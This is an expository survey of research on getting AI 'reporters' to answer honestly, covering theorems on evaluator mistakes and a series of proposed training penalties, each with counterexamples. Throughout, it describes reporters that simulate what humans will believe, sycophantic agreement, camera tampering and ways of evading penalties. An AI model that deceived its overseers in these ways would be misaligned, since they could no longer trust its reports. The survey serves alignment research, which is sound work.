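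In the other experiment, a model checked one-digit sums for a user. When a sum was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing with the user. A label in the prompt indicated how suggestible the evaluator was, that is, how large s was. Training used values of s between 0.5 and 1.5, and the test used 0. The model approved 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% without labels. In six of the nine training runs, the model learnt to respond strongly to the label, but in the other three it kept agreeing with the user.

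These results show that a model can sometimes extrapolate a trend in its evaluators slightly beyond the training data. They hardly test the case that worries the Alignment Research Center. "Unbiased" lies between the progressive and conservative profiles rather than beyond them. In the arithmetic task, the correct answer already earns more reward whenever s is below 1, so many of the training evaluators rewarded the truth. A closer test would exclude from training every evaluator who could detect the trick, then ask the model to answer as one who could.

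### When the evaluator makes learnable mistakes

Friedl and colleagues turn the informal argument into two theorems, using the same causal influence diagrams they use to define honesty. The reporter, which they call an agent, gives an answer D to a question about a variable Y. An evaluator with a limited view forms its own best guess E. The agent scores 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. An agent is robustly capable on a set of conditions if it behaves optimally, by this score, under each of them. They call an agent that always answers with the evaluator's best guess an evaluation simulator. This generalises the human simulator to evaluators that need not be people.

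Their first theorem concerns learnable mistakes. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, in some training condition, the most likely value of E given what the agent observes differs from the most likely value of Y. This excludes random slips, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent can tell that the diamond is gone. If a careless evaluator marks such episodes correctly 70% of the time and slips at random otherwise, "gone" gets an average reward of 0.7 and "safe" gets 0.3, so the honest answer still gets more reward. But if a screen fools the evaluator 95% of the time, "safe" gets an average reward of 0.95 whenever there is a screen.

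Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. The argument has four steps:

1. A learnable mistake gives a case where the evaluator's likeliest answer differs from the likeliest truth.
2. The score rewards agreement with the evaluator, so the optimal answer is the evaluator's.
3. A robustly capable agent gives the optimal answer.
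4. Such an agent also has an accurate model of the world, so it doesn't believe the answer it gives.

The last step relies on a theorem from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They showed that an environment's causal structure can be reconstructed, at least approximately, from how an agent behaves under a large enough set of changes to that environment. If the agent's score is below the best possible by a small amount δ, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to δ. An agent that adapts this well must therefore have learnt roughly how its environment works.

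The first theorem inherits several limits from this result, which are listed in the appendix to the impossibility paper. It covers tasks with one decision and one score, and it holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions need finely tuned numbers. For example, a variable might affect how widely the score varies but not its average, in which case the agent's behaviour would not reveal it. The best behaviour must also depend on conditions in the environment, since otherwise the agent has nothing to adapt to. The agent's decision must not affect its score by changing the environment. A reporter that only answers questions meets this condition, but the vault's controller does not, because its actions move things in the room. Friedl and colleagues point to later work that partly lifts this last restriction.

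Step 4 also requires more than good performance in training, because Richens and Everitt assume near-optimal behaviour under every mixture of local changes to the environment. An agent that performs well only in the training conditions might repeat the evaluator's mistake because it has the same false belief, and its wrong answer would then be honest. So the theorem is most worrying for very capable systems, where Christiano and colleagues also expect the problem to arise.

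There is some evidence that training corrects mistakes in weaker systems. Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which strong models learnt from weaker models' labels and avoided some of the weaker models' errors. They suggest that the errors that survive are the systematic ones, the theorem's learnable mistakes, where a simple bad habit such as flattering the user greatly lowers the loss.

### When the evaluator makes none

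The second theorem removes the mistakes from training. It has four premises:

1. The score in training is agreement with the evaluator's best guess.
2. In every training condition, that guess matches the likeliest truth.
3. In at least one condition outside training, it does not.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training conditions.

Friedl and colleagues conclude that the strategy may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. In their example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from snippets that an engineer has labelled without error. During training, the correct answer is always the one the engineer would give. The model is later given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, so the two answers can differ.

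The proof compares a goal that rewards the answer most likely to be true with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. Under the second and third premises, the same behaviour is optimal for both goals throughout training, but their optimal answers differ in some case outside it. An agent that pursues agreement everywhere therefore performs perfectly in training, and an indifferent strategy provides no basis for rejecting it. Unlike the first theorem, this one doesn't depend on the result about causal models, because it only requires that such an agent exists.

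The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. The appendix counts a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might output either. So the "may" in the conclusion describes the developers' ignorance, and the theorem implies nothing about how often training would produce a simulator, which could be nearly always or almost never. Given its four premises, the proof adds little to what Christiano and colleagues had argued in 2021, but the premises make clear what a solution has to deny.

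### What the theorems leave open

Training based only on behaviour need not be indifferent. According to the abstract of the impossibility paper, no strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, but the theorem itself assumes indifference. Gradient descent favours some functions over others. Harris and colleagues cite several studies in which neural networks tended to settle on simpler functions, or learnt them first. If somebody showed that gradient descent favours honest reporters, the fourth premise would fail without any change to the feedback. Nobody has shown this, and a human simulator may well be simpler than an honest reporter.

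Behaviour can also rule out some possibilities without narrowing them to one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an agent whose goal is known but whose model of the world is not. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments to raise an outcome Y, which also depends on blood pressure. They give two models of these effects that predict identical data in training. Patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The chances that Y = 1, calculated from their equations, are as follows.

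| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under both models | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Blood pressure fixed, one model | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Blood pressure fixed, the other model | 4/5 | 2/5 |

Observers can't tell from past behaviour which treatment the system will now choose, though in other cases they can. Bellot and colleagues derive a test for when observers can be sure that an agent will avoid some decision, and the test is easier to pass if the new condition was already common in training. The test is little help with the vault, because undetectable thefts are the one kind of episode missing from the labelled data.

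The theorems also don't rule out penalties on how a reporter works internally. A strategy that uses such a penalty can score two reporters differently even if they give the same answers, so the second theorem doesn't apply to it. The problem shown by the first theorem is harder to avoid. If the labels contain learnable mistakes, the honest reporter's loss is k / N higher than the simulator's, and a penalty can select the honest reporter only if it outweighs that difference.

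## Penalties on how the reporter computes its answers

Christiano and colleagues look for penalties that favour honest reporters by falling on the human simulator and sparing the direct translator. They describe a counterexample to every penalty they try. Most of the counterexamples rely on the translator having to deal with the predictor's Bayes net, which the breaker can make as large as the argument needs, while the simulator's work depends mainly on the human's net, which stays the same size.

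Their appendix writes the penalties as short programs for one kind of predictor, a variational autoencoder. One part of it takes the earlier footage and the proposed actions and gives a probability distribution over a list of numbers, z, that describes what will happen. A second part does the same but also sees the later footage. A third turns z into a forecast of that footage. Training lowers

predictor's loss = gap between the two distributions over z − log P(later footage | z)

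which pushes the distribution reached in advance towards the one reached with hindsight. Here z is the predictor's state. The appendix adds each penalty to the reporter's loss with a weight of 0.1, though the size of the weight makes no difference when both reporters answer every training question well.

### Complexity

The direct translator needs only a function for each human concept, while the human simulator needs the concepts and everything people know about how they relate. The simulator therefore seems larger, so a penalty on size should favour the translator. The appendix uses the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters as the measure of size. Early stopping or weight decay might serve the same purpose, but Christiano and colleagues expect the same counterexample to defeat essentially all such measures.

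Developers can favour the translator further by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for a single question. A translator that only locates diamonds needs very few concepts, whereas a simulator needs the whole human model to answer even that question well. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because developers could require a general reporter to agree with it.

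The breaker replies by enlarging the predictor. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the human model takes 1 million parameters, and doing inference in it and extracting the footage take another 100,000. Suppose also that a full translator needs one parameter for every 100 in the predictor, and a translator for one question needs one for every 10,000.

| Predictor | Translator, all questions | Translator, one question | Simulator |
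|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 100,000 | 1.1 million |
| 100 billion | 1 billion | 10 million | 1.1 million |

The penalty stops favouring the full translator once the predictor passes 110 million parameters. Asking a single question raises this threshold to 11 billion.

This argument depends on the assumption that the translator keeps growing. If its size levelled off below 1.1 million, the penalty would favour it for every predictor. Christiano and colleagues argue only that there is no obvious upper bound. Their example is a reporter that counts the people in a room. If the predictor models the room as rigid bodies, this is fairly easy, but each further layer (molecules, then atoms, then fields) may make the function from the predictor's variables to "person" more complex. They admit that the example is not very realistic and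 that physics has a limited number of layers. They also think translation is plausibly already complex for existing networks, whose inner workings are hard to follow.

The first row of the table suggests another plan, which some entrants in the 2022 contest proposed. Developers could start with a simple predictor, for which the translator incurs a smaller penalty, and then train a series of slightly more capable predictors. The penalty would apply to the change from each reporter to the next, and a small update to an honest reporter should incur less of it than replacing that reporter with a simulator. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor may acquire a new way of forecasting. In the Game of Life, for example, one can forecast cell by cell or by following gliders, the five-cell objects that move diagonally. A predictor might average the two methods, giving the new one very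 little weight at first. The new method's influence grows smoothly, but the translator needs a complete new component as soon as the method appears. If that component is larger than a simulator, training adds a simulator for the new method, and the reporter's honesty then depends on which method produced the information.

### Computation time

Developers could also penalise the time the reporter takes to answer, which they would calculate from its architecture and the input. To say what a person would think about the diamond, the simulator has to do inference in the whole human net, while the translator looks the answer up. A large predictor is a problem for this penalty too. If its net has 10¹³ nodes, the translator may have to look at a great many of them, and even a quick operation on each adds up.

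But the simulator's running time isn't fixed either. The simulator that the proposals for better training data did not rule out does the best inference it can in the human net, and inference about the real world can use almost any amount of computation. A translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done, and the computation this saves may grow with the size of the predictor.

The training questions determine whether the saving is large enough. If exact inference in the human net were possible, the simulator's running time would be constant again, and a large enough predictor would make translation slower than simulation. Encrypted messages rule out exact inference in general, but the translator could also fail on a question about an encrypted message's contents, because the predictor may be unable to read it either. The builder needs questions that are hard to answer from the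 footage but easy to answer from the predictor's state. Translation must also save more time than any other change to the simulator would. Nobody has shown how to collect such questions, but Christiano and colleagues could not rule them out, and they found this approach more hopeful than any they had considered before.

Looking up a stored answer is faster than working one out, so a strong enough penalty on time favours a reporter that has memorised answers to the training questions and is useless for any others. Developers can prevent this by also penalising the reporter's size, but the size penalty again counts against the translator when the predictor is large.

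### Variables computed late

The forecast footage is the last thing the predictor computes. A direct translator can answer without it, since the variables that represent the diamond are computed earlier, whereas a human simulator needs the footage to work out what a person would conclude from it. Developers could therefore let the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read and penalise it for all the computation used to produce them. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, or it could read only the predictor's inputs and repeat the predictor's work without penalty.

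The appendix does this by changing the reporter's input. The predictor produces z by starting from random numbers and computing the entries in turn. The reporter receives those random numbers instead of z, along with the earlier footage and the actions. To use any later variable, it must recompute that variable and everything leading up to it, and the penalty is the reporter's total computation time.

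Suppose a thief puts up a screen that shows an untouched room, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. The simulator has to follow events until the screen rips, because the rip is what would alert a person watching.

Sometimes, though, a reporter can work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. If computing each further variable takes a lot of computation, a fast reporter will look for any argument that already settles the answer. An honest reporter stops when it finds an argument that the diamond is in the room, but a dishonest one also stops when it finds an argument that people will *believe* the diamond is in the room, so it often finishes sooner. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robber who first tampers with the camera so skilfully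 that nobody will ever find a clue, and who will steal the diamond only if the theft can remain undetected. At the moment of tampering, it is not yet settled whether the robber will take the diamond, but it is already settled that no one will think so, and the dishonest reporter can answer that the diamond is safe without computing anything further.

The penalty favours the extra stopping rule if it ever saves time on a training question without changing the answer, even if no training episode includes such a robber. However, this cheating reporter must recognise arguments about where the diamond really is as well as simulate a human, so part of it must be able to translate, and that part might be worth extracting.

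### Reading fewer activations

Several contest entries penalised the reporter according to how many activations it reads, wherever they occur in the computation. The Alignment Research Center sorted these entries by who or what chooses the activations. Other entries rewarded answers that vary with the state, or required answers to change smoothly as the state changes.

If the reporter chooses which activations to read separately for each input, the penalty fails again in the case of the careful robber, because a few activations may reveal what people will believe, while revealing the truth would take many more. Some entrants proposed training a second network, a reconstructor, to predict the footage from whatever the reporter had read, and penalising the reporter when the reconstructor succeeded. This proposal has the same problem, because some sets of activations reveal what people will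 believe without revealing much about the footage.

Developers could instead have the reporter answer each question from a small, fixed set of the predictor's activations. This would suit a predictor that simulates a grid and stores each region of space in its own place. But a predictor might keep a list of statements in some internal language and add to it as it detects new facts. Where it stores "the diamond is in the bag" could then depend on what it detected earlier, or on arbitrary details, so no fixed set would reliably contain the answer. The Alignment Research Center calls a reporter "local" if each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables, and it doesn't think a direct translator can always be local.

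The remaining option is to give each of many reporters a random selection of activations, in the hope that some selections permit translation but not simulation. This fails if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that translation needs 1,000 particular activations and simulation needs 10 others. Keeping each activation with probability 0.999 gives

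P(all 1,000 survive) = 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

P(at least one of the 10 is missing) = 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

so about 0.4% of selections permit only translation, and no other probability does noticeably better. Among several thousand reporters a few would have to be honest, which might be good enough. If translation needs a million activations, however, the best achievable share falls to about 0.0004%. The counterexample is therefore a matter of degree, and it becomes serious as the translator spreads over more of the predictor.

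### Compressing the state

A further network could condense the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer won a prize for a proposal in this family. In the version that the Alignment Research Center analyses, a compressor turns the state into a shorter description Z, from which it must be possible to answer a large set of questions. Training keeps Z as short as possible, or penalises it if a reconstructor can recover the footage from it. Without the footage, a reporter should find it hard to tell what people will believe. (Compression can also serve to strip hidden messages out of a reporter's answers, which is a different use.)

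But the compressor can itself simulate a person who saw the footage. It can work out what that person would believe, draw a possible world from those beliefs, and encode it as briefly as possible, treating worlds as the same if they give the same answers to all the questions. Z then contains only the answers. No reconstructor can recover more of the footage than the answers imply, but the answers include every mistake the person would make. This description may also be shorter than any that would allow direct translation, because it leaves out everything in the state that means nothing to people.

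It is not clear that a compressor could do this in a reasonable time, since the most obvious way would be to list every possible world. The Alignment Research Center accepts that compression makes a dishonest reporter's job harder, and that its counterexample needs the further pessimistic assumption that some shortcut comes close to the ideal code. It expects a real compressor to mix the two methods, translating in some places and imitating people in others.

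### Working with many predictors

A direct translator is like a dictionary for one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the 38th node equals the 187th, which is meaningless in any other net. A human simulator uses only the nodes that represent the footage and actions, so it gives sensible answers with any predictor that represents these in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider the penalty

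log(number of predictors the reporter works well with)

An example shows the reason for the logarithm. Suppose a predictor takes 1,000 bits to write down, and only eight possible predictors give sensible answers when combined with a certain reporter. Anyone who has the reporter needs just 3 more bits to identify the predictor, because 2³ = 8. The reporter's parameters then translate the predictor and also supply the other 997 bits of its description, so a translator with many parameters might add little to the total length of predictor and reporter together.

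Nobody can count the compatible predictors directly, so the appendix measures how easily a search finds a simpler one. Let L be the size of a predictor plus a charge for any implausible answers the reporter gives when attached to it. Gradient descent looks for the alternative predictor with the lowest L, and

penalty = L(actual predictor) − L(best alternative) + size of the reporter

The difference is large for a human simulator, which works with much simpler predictors, and close to zero for a translator, which works with hardly any others. The plausibility check has to cover conditional probabilities as well as single answers. Otherwise the best alternative is a predictor that assigns zero probability to anything interesting ever happening, and almost any reporter gives plausible answers when attached to it.

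A human simulator can evade this penalty by storing a copy of the intended predictor. Before each answer, it compares one randomly chosen part of the predictor with its copy and gives a nonsense answer if they differ. Such a reporter works with exactly one predictor, and the comparison takes almost no time. A reporter can evade the formula in the appendix with even fewer resources by storing only the predictor's size and giving nonsense answers when attached to anything smaller, so that the search never finds a smaller alternative.

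Two contest entries tried to close this gap by also penalising any reporter that developers could easily convert into one that works with many predictors. The reporter with the stored copy seems to fit this description, because developers could convert it by removing the check. The Alignment Research Center answers that the reporter could be obfuscated so thoroughly that removing the check is as hard as learning to simulate people from scratch.

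If the reporter has to store the whole predictor, the trick needs as many parameters as it takes to describe the predictor. The penalty therefore fails most clearly when the predictor is simple to describe, while the complexity and time penalties fail when the predictor has a huge number of nodes. To defeat all three penalties at once, the breaker needs a predictor that is simple to describe but has a huge number of nodes.

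### Cells and gliders

The Game of Life provides one. Its rules fit in three lines:

1. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
2. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
3. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

A predictor that applies these rules is a very small program, because it uses the same few parameters for every cell. But its net has a node for each cell at each step, so the net can be arbitrarily large.

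The people in this world see only counts of live cells. They explain these counts with five kinds of object and two catch-all categories, "active" and "stable", for regions they can't make sense of. They know, for example, that an active region emits a five-cell object on 2% of steps and a thirteen-cell object on 0.1%, and that the larger one travels in a straight line at twice the speed. They don't know how the cells in either object are arranged.

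A translator has to store every cell of these arrangements and compare them with the grid, so its size and running time grow in proportion to the object. The simulator stores only how the object behaves. A large spaceship can behave as simply as a small one, and Christiano and colleagues assume that people watching larger objects would also see the world more coarsely, so the simulator's size and running time grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the translator is both longer and slower than the simulator, even though the predictor's rules still fit in three lines.

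An earlier write-up, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, describes what tampering would look like in this world. People there protect something valuable behind thick walls of still life, patterns that never change. An adversary converts part of a wall into "soup", cells that change constantly, but arranges it so that the cell count stays steady. The people see the same count as before and conclude that the wall is intact. A reporter that works from counts would give the same answer, even though the cells in the predictor's state show that the wall has gone. The write-up also explains why the bad reporter might add very little to a model. Answering such questions already requires both the true rules and the human account of the world, so the reporter only has to go from one to the other through the observations.

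One objection is that the predictor isn't so simple. To forecast footage of a room, it must know how atoms behave and which arrangements of atoms are likely at the start, and some of those arrangements are people, with all their psychology. That knowledge is complex, so storing a copy should take a lot of space. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work. A human simulator contains a description of how people answer questions, so it supplies the predictor's knowledge of people just as well as a translator does, and the rest of the predictor may still be simple. They don't consider the question completely settled.

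Another proposal is to make the translator shorter. A reporter for a predictor that reasons about quarks would not have to spell out which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. It could specify that diamonds are some kind of arrangement that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle, then search for a kind that fits everything else people know about diamonds. A few facts might be enough to identify the right one. But the search will settle on a human simulator unless something excludes it, and it isn't clear that any simple restriction does.

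### Inconsistency across inputs

All of these penalties apply to one input at a time. A human simulator also treats each input separately, giving whichever answer will convince a person, so its answers might look inconsistent when compared. For example, it might report tampering in one episode but not in another that differs only in that people can't see the tampering.

The appendix gives a subtler example. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault intervenes. Over some range of inputs, the vault stops the robber 1% of the time and tampers with the camera 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about 2% of cases. Let X be a property of the vault's actions that looks innocuous but helps to corrupt the camera's software, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory. Given X, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering. People can notice X but don't see why it matters,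 so they still assign 1%.

Given X, the diamond looks safe about 50% of the time. When it does, the human simulator concludes, as a person would, that either the vault stopped the robber or the camera was tampered with, and that the two are equally likely. Over many inputs with X, it therefore reports tampering 25% of the time and a successful defence 25% of the time. If these reports were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases, but the simulator reports both in fewer than 1%, because either one is enough to explain the footage. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defence in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as expected if the two are independent. A penalty on unexplained negative correlations like the simulator's would favour the translator.

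Christiano and colleagues hoped that consistency would be hard to fake, because the reporter has no information about which of exponentially many other inputs people will compare with the current one. They compare this to the result in complexity theory that a weak checker can verify far more by questioning two provers separately than by questioning one. But they suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth.

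For the correlation test, they sketch one:

1. Start with the human simulator's answers.
2. Find properties for which simulation produces a suspicious correlation.
3. Alter the answers to push that correlation the other way, without changing what they imply about the footage.

This may even produce answers that look *more* consistent than honest ones, because people's expectations contain errors and a translator does not adjust its answers to fit those errors.

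The second and third steps require information about where people go wrong. In the example, the reporter needs the fact that X makes the diamond look safe more often than people expect. It could get this by running the predictor on many inputs with X, but that would take longer than translating. The breaker therefore gives the reporter a model of intermediate size. If the human net has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹² × N, a net of size 2N might reveal most of the human errors. The reporter could run this net many times with a tiny fraction of the computation that translation needs.

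A participant in the contest's discussion thread challenged this step. Let X₁ be a trick that the intermediate model understands and X₂ one that only the full predictor understands. The cheating reporter passes the test on inputs with X₁, but on inputs with X₂ it fails because it cannot identify which correlation to correct, so the translator does better overall. The participant expected a model of size 2N to fix only a small fraction of the discrepancies between a model of size N and one a trillion times larger, and asked why it should fix most of them.

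The respondent replied that the cheating reporter can make up for slightly worse consistency with better speed and simplicity, and that the trillion-fold model is not much better at prediction than the one of size 2N. Even a vague idea of how far people's probabilities are off would remove most of a suspicious correlation, and the largest correlations should come from the largest errors, which the intermediate model is likely to share with the predictor. The participant then asked about a test on which the translator always scored best. The respondent conceded that it wouldn't be clear how to extend the counterexample to such a test, but suspected it could be done.

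The participant seems to have the stronger argument. If a model of size 2N predicts almost as well as one a trillion times larger, the vault's owner has little reason to build the larger one, and a translator for the smaller one would need little computation. The counterexample therefore needs a predictor whose extra size helps run the vault but barely affects the correlations people check. That could happen if the extra knowledge matters only in rare situations, but the reply gives no argument for this. However, nobody has produced a consistency test on which honest answers reliably score best, and without one a stronger penalty may reward better cheating.

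### Reasons for consistency and combined penalties

Christiano and colleagues were most interested in a variation based on why a reporter's answers are consistent. A translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's variables are, whereas a simulator searches for a consistent story. If developers could trace the explanation for this consistency, they might penalise explanations that are long or that depend more on the reporter than on the predictor.

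The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a small case. Two sensors lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires on 0.1% of steps. By chance, the second should fire exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of steps, but it does so on 0.01%. Treating all cells as independent does not explain the excess. Adding that the starting grid sometimes contains a glider, which moves one cell diagonally every four steps, raises the estimate to 0.004%. To decide whether a glider caused a particular pair of signals, one checks whether the events in the explanation happened. The center originally hoped that the simplest explanation of the training data would leave out unusual causes, so that the check would not count them as gliders. It judged that this approach works better than other penalties on reporters but does not always work, and it moved on to a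 different way of using explanations.

Christiano and colleagues also describe what they would do if they had a powerful AI and little time to prepare. They would train many reporters under different combinations of penalties, including the penalty on late variables and a mixture of complexity, time and compatibility with other predictors. They would then treat a plan as dangerous if *any* reporter described tampering. A reporter that fails on new inputs will most likely fail by saying what people would have said, so a lone alarming answer deserves more trust than the majority's answer. This argument fails if training rewards any of the reporters for being alarming, or for being different for its own sake. They thought the approach might plausibly cope with an ontology mismatch in practice, but would almost certainly fail for predictors large enough to do their own learning or planning.

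## Comparing distance between states with difference between answers

Checks for consistency across inputs compare a reporter's answers with each other, but they ignore how differently the predictor represents those inputs. Several proposals add that comparison. They take two of the predictor's states and work out

change ratio = difference between the answers / distance between the states

Some proposals reward a high ratio, and others penalise it. A third group fixes the new answer in advance and searches for the smallest edit to the state that produces it. All of them need a way to measure how far apart two states are.

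### Distances on states

A state is a list of numbers. A distance assigns a number to each pair of states. That number is zero exactly when the states are identical, is the same in both directions, and never exceeds the total distance through a third state (the triangle inequality). Many formulas meet these conditions, and they can rank the same two edits differently. Suppose edit A adds 3 to a single variable, while edit B adds 0.02 to each of 100 variables. A is larger if distance is the sum of the absolute changes, but B is larger if distance is the number of variables changed.

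| Distance | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of variables changed | 1 | 100 |
| Total magnitude (sum of the changes, ignoring sign) | 3 | 2 |
| Euclidean (square root of the sum of the squared changes) | 3 | 0.2 |

Edit A is the smaller one by the first measure and the larger one by the other two.

Distance measures can also disagree in trained networks. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) compared sets of inputs to small networks by how many groups of linked neurons the sets shared and by the distance between their average activations. In one network, the first measure gave the same distance for every pair of input sets. The second, which compared the directions of the averages, gave 0.81 to 0.83 for neighbouring sets and 1.0 for opposite ones.

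Researchers use other distances, and each rests on an assumption about what matters in a state. *HOLE* (2025), a method for studying activations, uses cosine distance by default. Cosine distance compares the directions of two lists of numbers but not their lengths, on the assumption that direction carries most of the meaning. Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much each variable varies and for correlations between variables. Geodesic distance is the length of the shortest route between two states through other states that the network produces.

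### Rewarding answers that respond to the state

If a safe vault and a hidden theft produce identical footage, a human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while a direct translator gives different answers. This suggests rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center describes two versions of this idea from the 2022 contest. One rewards answers that are hard to predict, and the other rewards answers that are sensitive to changes in the predictor's state.

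The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a random seed, the starting number for making random choices. The reporter works out how likely each possible world would seem to a person who had seen the footage. It then uses arbitrary digits of the state to pick one of these worlds and answers as if that world were real. Its answers therefore change with the state, but in ways unrelated to what the state represents.

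Such a reporter can even vary its answers more than an honest one. Suppose that thieves leave through the door 90% of the time and through the window 10% of the time, and that people who see the footage think the two equally likely. An honest reporter's answers have about 0.47 bits of unpredictability each, while the random reporter's have a full bit, the maximum for a question with two answers. The random reporter is also not penalised on the labelled data, because people don't label questions they are unsure about.

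Nobody would design such a reporter, but it counts as a counterexample under the contest rules. The Alignment Research Center told entrants to expect counterexamples in which the model chooses its outputs to minimise whatever loss the developers wrote down. Christiano and colleagues had already noted that the reporter that checks the predictor against a stored copy can be more sensitive to the predictor's details than the honest reporter is.

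### Subtracting what the footage explains

A proposal published in June 2022, which had received an honorable mention in the contest, tries to reward only the right kind of sensitivity. It gives the reporter the predictor's whole probability distribution over what happened, instead of one world drawn from it. It then uses two gradients. Here a gradient is a list of numbers that gives how fast some output changes as each probability in the distribution changes. Let

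- g be the gradient of the reporter's answer;
- P be the operation that removes from g every part that lies in the directions in which the forecast footage changes.

The penalty is

R = ‖g‖ / ‖Pg‖

where the double bars mean Euclidean length. If the answer changes only when the footage does, Pg is zero and the penalty is infinite. If the answer doesn't depend on the footage at all, R is 1, its lowest value.

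The screen and the diamond from the three-node net make a small test. The predictor's distribution consists of four probabilities:

1. p₁, for a screen with the diamond behind it;
2. p₂, for a screen with no diamond;
3. p₃, for no screen and a diamond;
4. p₄, for neither.

The camera shows a diamond in the first three cases, so the gradient of the footage is (1, 1, 1, 0), if we treat the four probabilities as separate variables. A translator reports p₁ + p₃, so its gradient is g = (1, 0, 1, 0). Two thirds of (1, 1, 1, 0) is the part of g that the footage explains. Removing it gives

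Pg = (1/3, −2/3, 1/3, 0)

R = √2 / √(2/3) = √3 ≈ 1.73

The penalty works as intended for a human simulator that reports p₁ + p₂ + p₃. Its gradient is (1, 1, 1, 0), so nothing remains and R is infinite.

The proposers argued that the random-seed counterexample does not apply, because their penalty is computed from the whole distribution rather than a sample from it. A simulator could still use the state to alter its answers at random, but it would then match the human labels less well, and the extra loss would favour the honest reporter.

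This reply seems too quick, because a gradient measures how steeply an answer changes, not how far. The simulator could add a tiny zigzag to its answer that rises and falls with a slope of 10 as p₂ changes but never moves the answer by more than 0.001. Its gradient would then be (1, 11, 1, 0) on the rising parts and (1, −9, 1, 0) on the falling ones, giving R values of about 1.36 and 1.12, both lower than the translator's 1.73. An evaluator comparing answers of 0.998 and 0.999 has no reason to penalise either.

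The subtraction can also remove too much. Suppose the footage contains a faint glare whenever there is a screen. This adds the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) to what P removes, and the translator's penalty rises to 2. Suppose the noise in the picture also depends on whether there is a diamond behind the screen, but too slightly for a person to notice. The footage then responds to p₁, p₂ and p₃ separately, P removes the translator's whole gradient, and R is infinite for both reporters. The formula treats everything in the footage as something people can see, but a real video has millions of pixels that could carry traces no person would notice.

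The proposers gave a different counterexample, in which the reporter reuses the predictor's model of people. If that model includes what people would think of any footage, whether or not anyone will see it, the reporter could consult the model and the actual footage separately and combine the results. The proposers thought that the reporter's measured dependence on the footage could then be arbitrarily small.

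### Penalising answers that jump

Sam Marks won a prize in the contest for a proposal that works in the opposite direction. A robber repeatedly puts up a screen that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. The first attempt takes 1 second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before, so the ninth takes about 0.004 seconds and the tenth about 0.002. A camera that takes 300 frames a second catches the ninth screen on its way up in at least one frame, but the tenth can go up entirely between two frames.

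| Attempt | Time to raise the screen | Direct translator: is the diamond in the room? | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | No | No |
| 2 | 0.5 s | No | No |
| 9 | 0.0039 s | No | No |
| 10 | 0.0020 s | No | Yes |

The room is almost the same in the last two attempts, yet the simulator's answer flips. If we count a flipped answer as 1 and measure the distance between the attempts by the time the screen takes, the simulator's change ratio is 1 / 0.00195 ≈ 512, and the translator's is 0. The Alignment Research Center's explanation is that a simulator in effect works backwards from observations to the world, and this reverse mapping may have sudden breaks even if the observations depend smoothly on the world.

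A regulariser could penalise the reporter for giving very different answers to inputs that put the predictor in nearly the same state. But the honest answers to some questions, such as whether a thief's hand reaches the diamond in time, also change abruptly between similar states. Developers could therefore apply the penalty only to questions whose answers people expect to change smoothly, such as those about the positions of objects.

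Taylor (2016) had described a related idea for an AI system whose goal is to put a sandwich in a room. The system learns a function φ that condenses each state of the world into a short list of numbers, and it scores a state s by how close it comes to a state g that certainly contains a sandwich:

U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖

If φ keeps the information that helps predict future observations, it should distinguish a real sandwich from a printed picture of one, because moving the camera would expose the picture. But the system might instead connect its sensors to a "delusion box", a virtual world that produces the same future observations as a real sandwich. φ could then predict those observations equally well without distinguishing the delusion box from a real sandwich.

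Taylor suggests limiting how far φ can move between one moment and the next. Just before the system enters the box, it can still look at the real, empty table, so φ should place that moment far from the sandwich. If the distance is 10 and φ can move by at most 1 per step, then by the triangle inequality the first moment inside the box is at least 9 away from the sandwich. This protects only the early moments. After ten steps φ could have reached the sandwich, and training φ to predict observations does not prevent this. Taylor presents the idea as worth exploring but not yet worked out. Christiano and colleagues liked the intuition behind it but could not turn it into a promising approach.

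### A predictor that stores sentences

Marks's proposal assumes that a small change in the predictor's state means a small change in the world. The counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences, whose state might include "the diamond is in the vault" among a thousand other statements. Inserting the word "not" changes very little of the state but reverses the fact that matters most. The direct translator has to change its answer, so its change ratio is high. If a screen in front of the camera keeps the footage the same, the human simulator's answer doesn't change, so the penalty favours the simulator.

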